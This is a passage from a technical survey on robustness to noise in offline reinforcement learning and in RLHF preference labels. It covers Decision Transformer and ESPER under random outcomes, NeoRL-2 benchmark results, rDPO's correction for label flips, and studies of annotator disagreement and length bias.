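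| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL estimates the average value of an action, so lucky and unlucky outcomes both count. It beat Decision Transformer on two of the three tasks, though it had done worse than Decision Transformer on Hopper logs with noisy states. The Connect Four result is unclear because the paper's text gives Decision Transformer a return of at most 0.2, which would be lower than CQL's.

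The researchers propose ESPER as a remedy. It groups trajectories by the agent's behaviour, so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help to predict the environment's random outcomes. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return and trains Decision Transformer's network on those labels. In the two-action example, the risky group would be labelled −5.5 and the safe group 5, so a request for the highest return would lead to the safe action.

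ESPER also assumes that the records are correct. If the −300s were recording errors, ESPER would still label the risky group −5.5 and avoid the better action, while plain Decision Transformer would choose correctly. A test with random outcomes and clean records favours ESPER, but Decision Transformer could do better if the outcomes were fixed and the records damaged.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related 2022 theorem by David Brandfonbrener and colleagues. It shows that methods that imitate high returns are guaranteed to find the best policy only under stronger assumptions than value-based methods need. One of these assumptions is that outcomes are nearly deterministic.

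### When imitating success is safe

Copying successful trajectories is still a common way to improve a policy, and it is not always harmful when outcomes depend partly on luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if success is a yes-or-no outcome and is itself the goal, imitating the successful trajectories exactly never lowers the success rate. The usual problem is that imitation changes the policy too little. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and appear equally often in the log, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

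Harm becomes possible when payoffs take many values and someone must decide which ones count as success. One faithful method rescales the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and counts each trajectory as a success with probability equal to its rescaled payoff. In the two-action example, −300 becomes 0, 5 becomes 0.984 and 10 becomes 1. The table compares this method with two simple cut-offs, starting from a log in which both actions appear equally often and assuming that the losses are real.

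| Trajectories to imitate | Share of safe choices | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50.0% | −0.25 |
| Successes under the faithful method | 50.9% | −0.16 |
| Payoff of at least 5 | 51.3% | −0.12 |
| Payoff above 5 | 0% | −5.50 |

The lower cut-off does slightly better than the faithful method, while the higher one selects only lucky gambles. Russo finds the same pattern in an example with 100 actions, where fairly high cut-offs gave much larger gains than the faithful method, but even higher ones favoured volatile actions with poor averages.

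These results answer part of the objection from Paster and colleagues, since they show that the danger comes from the choice of target. But a user who has only logged data may not know which target is too high. The guarantee also applies to exact imitation, which a network trained on limited data will only approximate.

### Delays and outside influences in NeoRL-2

Gambling tasks isolate the effect of luck, but they are far simpler than a factory or a hospital. Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *NeoRL-2*, based a benchmark on difficulties they had met when applying offline reinforcement learning in practice. It has seven simulated tasks:

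- Pipeline: control the flow at the far end of a 100-metre water pipe by adjusting the inlet gate, while the target flow changes at random about three times per run.
- Simglucose: control a diabetic patient's medication, which acts with a delay, while the patient eats at random times.
- RocketRecovery: land a rocket in wind.
- RandomFrictionHopper: move the one-legged robot on ground whose friction changes from run to run.
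- DMSD: push two masses, linked by springs and dampers, to target positions.
- Fusion: keep a simulated fusion reactor near a target state, using only 2,000 training records.
- SafetyHalfCheetah: run fast without breaking a safety limit, which ends the run with a large penalty.

A delay can look like randomness. The gate setting in Pipeline affects the outlet only after the water has travelled along the pipe. Two records with the same current flow and gate setting can lead to different results when the water already in the pipe differs. Both records are correct and the results aren't random, but a method without access to earlier settings can't tell the two situations apart.

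The logs are also narrower than those in most earlier benchmarks. Industrial controllers rarely try new actions, so Gao and colleagues collected data with rules of middling quality that always respond to the same situation in the same way. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches a policy trained directly in the simulator, and they count a task as solved at 95.

The table compares the logged behaviour with three existing methods and a newer one, ACPO, from *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026). TD3+BC combines value estimates with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. ACPO adjusts the form and strength of such a penalty during training.

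| Task | Logged behaviour | CQL | EDAC | TD3+BC | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 69.3 | 81.1 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
| Simglucose | 73.9 | 11.0 | 8.1 | 74.2 | 94.9 |
| RocketRecovery | 75.3 | 74.3 | 65.7 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| RandomFrictionHopper | 28.7 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 29.5 | 33.7 |
| DMSD | 56.6 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 74.9 |
| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 54.6 | 61.8 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 73.6 | 71.2 | 53.1 | 68.6 | 67.1 |

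None of the nine methods that Gao and colleagues tested solved any task, and none beat the logged behaviour by five points on more than three of the seven tasks. These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because the researchers chose each method's settings by testing in the simulator, which a plant operator could not do. EDAC had the best score on DMSD but one of the worst on Simglucose, where copying the logged behaviour would have scored 75.1.

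ACPO did much better a year later. It beat the logged behaviour by more than five points on five tasks and passed the 95-point mark on Pipeline. But its scores varied widely over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.7 on Simglucose, and it did worse than the logged behaviour on SafetyHalfCheetah.

The benchmark shows that methods can struggle under realistic conditions, but not which condition is responsible, because it has no version of Pipeline without the delay or of RocketRecovery without the wind. Small logs, narrow behaviour and safety limits could explain many of the low scores. In RandomFrictionHopper, the friction stays constant during a run and the agent can observe it, so the task tests adaptation to friction more than handling of randomness. Gao and colleagues say they aimed to reproduce typical difficulties rather than build accurate simulators.

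The agent's actions do not affect wind or mealtimes. According to Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, such outside factors account for most of the randomness in many practical systems. They proved that a method can learn from much less experience if it separates these factors from what the agent can affect. A separate record of the outside factors could also help distinguish errors from rare events. If a rocket's log shows a sudden sideways jump, a gust in an independent wind reading from the same second would make a faulty position sensor less likely.

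Random outcomes also make scores harder to interpret, because even the best possible policy sometimes loses. In NeoRL-2, a score of 100 marks a good policy that may not be the best one. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a policy and its values first, then constructs a noisy system in which that policy is provably optimal. The gap between a method's average return and the optimum then measures only the loss that a better policy would avoid. But these systems are mathematical constructions, so their noise may not resemble the noise in a real pipeline or patient.

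## Human preference labels: random flips and real disagreement

The standard method for tuning chatbots on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores each answer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, while keeping it close to its original version.

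Each preference label has two possible values, so researchers test robustness by flipping some of them, as they do with image labels. But two people can choose differently because they want different things from an answer, and then neither label is a mistake.

### Close calls and clear choices

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the reward of answer a, the chance that a person prefers a to b is

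P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The table applies the formula to three pairs of answers, where the better answer is the one with the higher reward.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Chance that two people agree | Chance of a label for the better answer after 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 64% |
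| 3 | 95% | 91% | 77% |

The Bradley–Terry model already contains instance-dependent noise. Under the model, people choose the worse answer 45% of the time when the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.2, and 5% of the time when it is 3. This noise is also useful, because if everyone always chose the better answer, their choices would reveal the order of the answers but not the size of the gap.

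The usual robustness test instead swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs picked uniformly at random, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. These random flips raise the error rate most for pairs that people rarely mislabel. A 20% flip rate raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 23% for the clearest pair but hardly changes it for the closest pair.

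### Correcting for a known flip rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward, r̂, as a measure of how much more likely the tuned model is to write that answer than the original model was. For a pair in which a person preferred a to b, the loss is

L(a, b) = −log σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted this loss to labels that flip with a known probability ε below one half. Their version, rDPO, uses

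L_robust(a, b) = [(1 − ε)·L(a, b) − ε·L(b, a)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why it works, suppose a is the true choice. The label is right with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average loss is

(1 − ε)·L_robust(a, b) + ε·L_robust(b, a) = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]·L(a, b)/(1 − 2ε) = L(a, b).

The L(b, a) terms cancel, which leaves the loss that clean labels would have given. Like Kearns's correction for random flips, this one needs more data. The learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many choices, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%.

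The cancellation requires the same flip rate for every pair. If a share q of the labels for a pair favour answer a, rDPO trains the model towards a preference for a of

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose the reward gap is 3, so that 95% of people truly prefer a, and the learner assumes a flip rate of 20%.

| Actual flip rate for this pair | Labels that favour a | Preference that rDPO aims for |
|---|---|---|
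| 20% | 77% | 95% |
| 0% | 95% | 125% |
| 60% | 41% | 35% |

The correction is exact in the first row. In the second row, its target is an impossible probability, so the loss keeps falling as the model's preference for a becomes more extreme. In the third row, most labels are wrong, and rDPO's target is slightly further from the truth than plain DPO's target of 41%. Knowing the average flip rate doesn't help, because if two thirds of the pairs have no flips and one third have 60%, the average is exactly the 20% that the learner assumed.

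Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO where its assumption holds. They trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward, which had a maximum of about 1. They kept only pairs of reviews whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, labelled the higher-scoring review as preferred, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. rDPO's reviews averaged a reward of 0.99, as high as with clean labels. Plain DPO averaged 0.88, and conservative DPO, which softens every label by the assumed flip rate, averaged 0.83.

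They also trained on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between helpful and harmless answers, without adding flips. They didn't know the true flip rate, so they tried values from 10% to 40% and got the best results at 10%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. The correction also strengthens every training step, so some of the gain may be unrelated to noise.

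*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the same dataset are noisy. A uniform flip rate can't be both 10% and 39%, so at least one figure must reflect something else, such as the share of pairs that are close calls.

### Six simulated teachers

Robots can learn from preferences too. A teacher watches two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated teachers, each of which departs from perfect judgement in at most one way.

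| Teacher | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the Oracle's choices at random |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls clips with similar rewards a tie |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

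The Myopic teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight. It therefore always undervalues the early steps, whereas the Mistake teacher's errors have no pattern.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE, which reuses past experience, beat PrefPPO in most environments, so the choice of teacher mostly affected how well the methods did rather than their ranking. This is a weak test of whether rankings change, because it compared only two methods, which differ mainly in how the robot learns from rewards, not in how they treat wrong labels.

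Both methods often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, and softening the labels helped only slightly. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, which never made a mistake.

### How often people agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has four judgements for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

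The researchers read samples of these disagreements and classified their causes, allowing more than one cause per disagreement. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24% of disagreements, respectively. Overall, more than 75% involved matters such as style, level of detail or an unclear request. Classifying the causes took judgement, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately well.

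Agreement rates can't separate mistakes from differences in taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time. This would happen if every pair had one right answer and people chose the wrong one at random 33% of the time, but also if nobody made errors and 67% of people preferred one argument in each pair. Asking the same people again could tell these cases apart, because people with settled tastes would repeat their choices while careless ones would often contradict themselves.

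Developers commonly combine the judgements by majority vote, which hides how close each vote was. If 73% of people prefer an answer, the majority of five people will prefer it 88% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these votes would learn a reward gap of about 1.95, almost twice the true gap of 1.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were too decisive. One trained on MultiPref majority labels gave the answer it rated higher an average probability of 79% when annotators agreed, and still 66% when most of them called the pair a tie. Its predictions on pairs that divided the annotators were similar to those on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual judgement instead of the majority label did not solve the problem.

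A robustness benchmark that treats the majority's choice as the clean label has the same problem, because a method can score well by learning to ignore a minority whose choices were not mistakes.

### Position, length and shared biases

Some people favour whichever answer they see first. If this adds b to the reward of the first answer, and the software randomises the order, the chance of choosing an answer that is better by d is

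½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

This is above one half whenever d is positive, so the better answer still wins more often than not. With d = 1 and b = 0.5, its chance of winning falls only from 73% to 72%. Randomising the order therefore turns a systematic preference for one position into something close to random noise.

Length is a property of the answer, so shuffling doesn't remove its effect. Suppose a short answer's reward is 0.5 higher than a long one's, but people add 1 to the long answer's reward because it looks more thorough. Only 38% will then choose the better answer, and asking more people will make the majority more likely to pick the worse one. With 20% random flips and no preference for length, 57% of the labels would favour the better answer, so a large enough majority vote would pick it.

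In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same argument about stress. If working conditions push many annotators' judgements in the same direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when each person works independently. They propose to test this hypothesis but have no data yet on whether such shifts occur.

The evidence on length is firmer. According to research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the chosen answers in preference datasets tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. Controlling for length also substantially changes how language models rank in crowdsourced comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar risk for other stylistic features, where a modest correlation in the training data can become a much stronger preference in the reward model.

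Removing the effect of length has drawbacks, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which two ways of reducing the length effect lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where length mattered. Removing the effect can also leave other biases in place. *BA-DPO* (2026) gives each annotator a separate bias term for a chosen attribute, and its experiments show that a bias on a second attribute remains after correcting for length.

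### Random and length-dependent flips

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on the length of the answers, using the same language model, Anthropic data and flip rates. One of the methods, Dr.DPO from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives more weight to answer pairs with labels to which the model already assigns a high probability. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer people had chosen.

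| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | DPO, length-dependent | Dr.DPO, length-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Dr.DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-dependent flips, it led by ten points at a 10% flip rate but trailed by five to seven points at higher rates. At 40%, Dr.DPO ranked the rejected answer above the chosen one more often than not.

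The weighting probably explains this reversal. A model can't predict random flips, so it rates the wrong labels as unlikely and Dr.DPO gives them less weight. If the flips depend on length, the model can learn the pattern and start to rate wrong labels as likely. Co-teaching failed in a similar way when image classifiers had labelled many different animals "frog". The individual scores are somewhat uncertain, since DPO did better with 20% length-dependent flips than with 10%. GAPO, the paper's own method, came first or tied for first in every row.

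In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested rDPO on structured flips. They scored each pair of answers with a randomly generated formula based on the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording was and how clearly the model preferred one. They then flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold, so the flip rate was 100% for some kinds of pair and zero for the rest.

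The results for rDPO were mixed. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a small model trained with rDPO identified the preferred answer more often than one trained with DPO at flip rates of 10% to 30%, but less often at 40% (47.7% against 51.9%). Its answers also beat the starting model's less often than the DPO model's did at every flip rate. On a second dataset, where the chosen and rejected answers differed more clearly, the rDPO model beat the starting model far more often than the DPO model did, for example 54% against 27% of the time at a flip rate of 40%. The main experiments include no uniform flips, so we can't tell from them how much of this is due to the pattern of the flips.

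Xu and colleagues' own method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, it was right 70.8% of the time, almost 17 percentage points ahead of the next best method. But FA-DPO had an advantage, because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that it uses to estimate them. They reduced this advantage by letting FA-DPO use only length, but real annotators may not follow such a formula.

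### Structured mistakes about robots

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares random flips with eight kinds of structured error on simulated robots. The experiments use RIME, a method built for random flips, which keeps labels that are plausible under its reward model and reverses very implausible ones. The table gives the robots' average reward after training with 30% of labels wrong.

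| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly those for clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those where the learned rewards are closest | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Mostly those where the joint forces differ most | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Those most likely to get past RIME's filter | 550 | 408 | 85 |

All four structured patterns, including the errors designed to evade RIME, did less harm than random flips for Walker and more harm for the other two robots. The averages come from five runs that often varied by more than 100 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

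Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter for wrong labels. Across the structured patterns and four noise rates, RIME did not rank first in 94% of the HalfCheetah tests, 63% of the Walker tests and 56% of the Quadruped tests. They take this as a sign that its filter does not work on structured noise. But if all four methods were equally good, RIME would not rank first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against it.

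They then replaced the artificial errors with those of vision-language models that judged pictures of the robots. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the smallest model chose wrongly 46% of the time, mostly between similar pictures. The robot still learned fairly well, scoring −201, compared with −2,237 after the same rate of random flips. But with a larger model that was wrong 7% of the time, random flips did less harm than the model's errors (−22 against −158). The larger models had only one run each.

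### Random flips as a first test

Random flips are still a sensible place to start, because the designer controls exactly which labels change and how many. They can also be used to test the theoretical predictions behind a method like rDPO. If a method fails with 10% random flips, as the two methods in B-Pref often did, it needs improvement regardless of what real errors look like.

Random flips are sometimes realistic. To protect annotators' privacy, a system can flip each choice with a set probability before storing it, so that nobody can be sure what a person chose. At one common privacy setting, that probability is 1/(e + 1), or about 27%. Because the system sets the flip rate, the rate is uniform and known, as rDPO assumes. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) found that rDPO beat DPO under these conditions.

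Structured errors can be easier to tolerate than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels instead of a simple choice. Shifting the labels systematically by one step barely lowered accuracy, while replacing half of them at random reduced it to 75.7% on a standard benchmark. The two tests differ in severity as well as pattern, because a one-step shift is a small error, whereas a random label can turn a strong preference into its opposite.

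The flip rate can change how methods rank even when all flips are random. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that plain DPO beat the robust methods on a health-care planning task with no added noise, while the paper's own robust method, DPO-PRO, did better as noise increased. A test that uses only high flip rates could therefore favour a method that does worse on carefully collected labels.

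Length-dependent flips are easy to add, since the designer only needs to count the words in each answer. Testing how a method handles differences in taste is harder, because any kind of label flip assumes that the original label was right. The designer instead needs each annotator's separate judgements, which Zhang and colleagues released for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Earlier versions of both datasets included only the combined labels.
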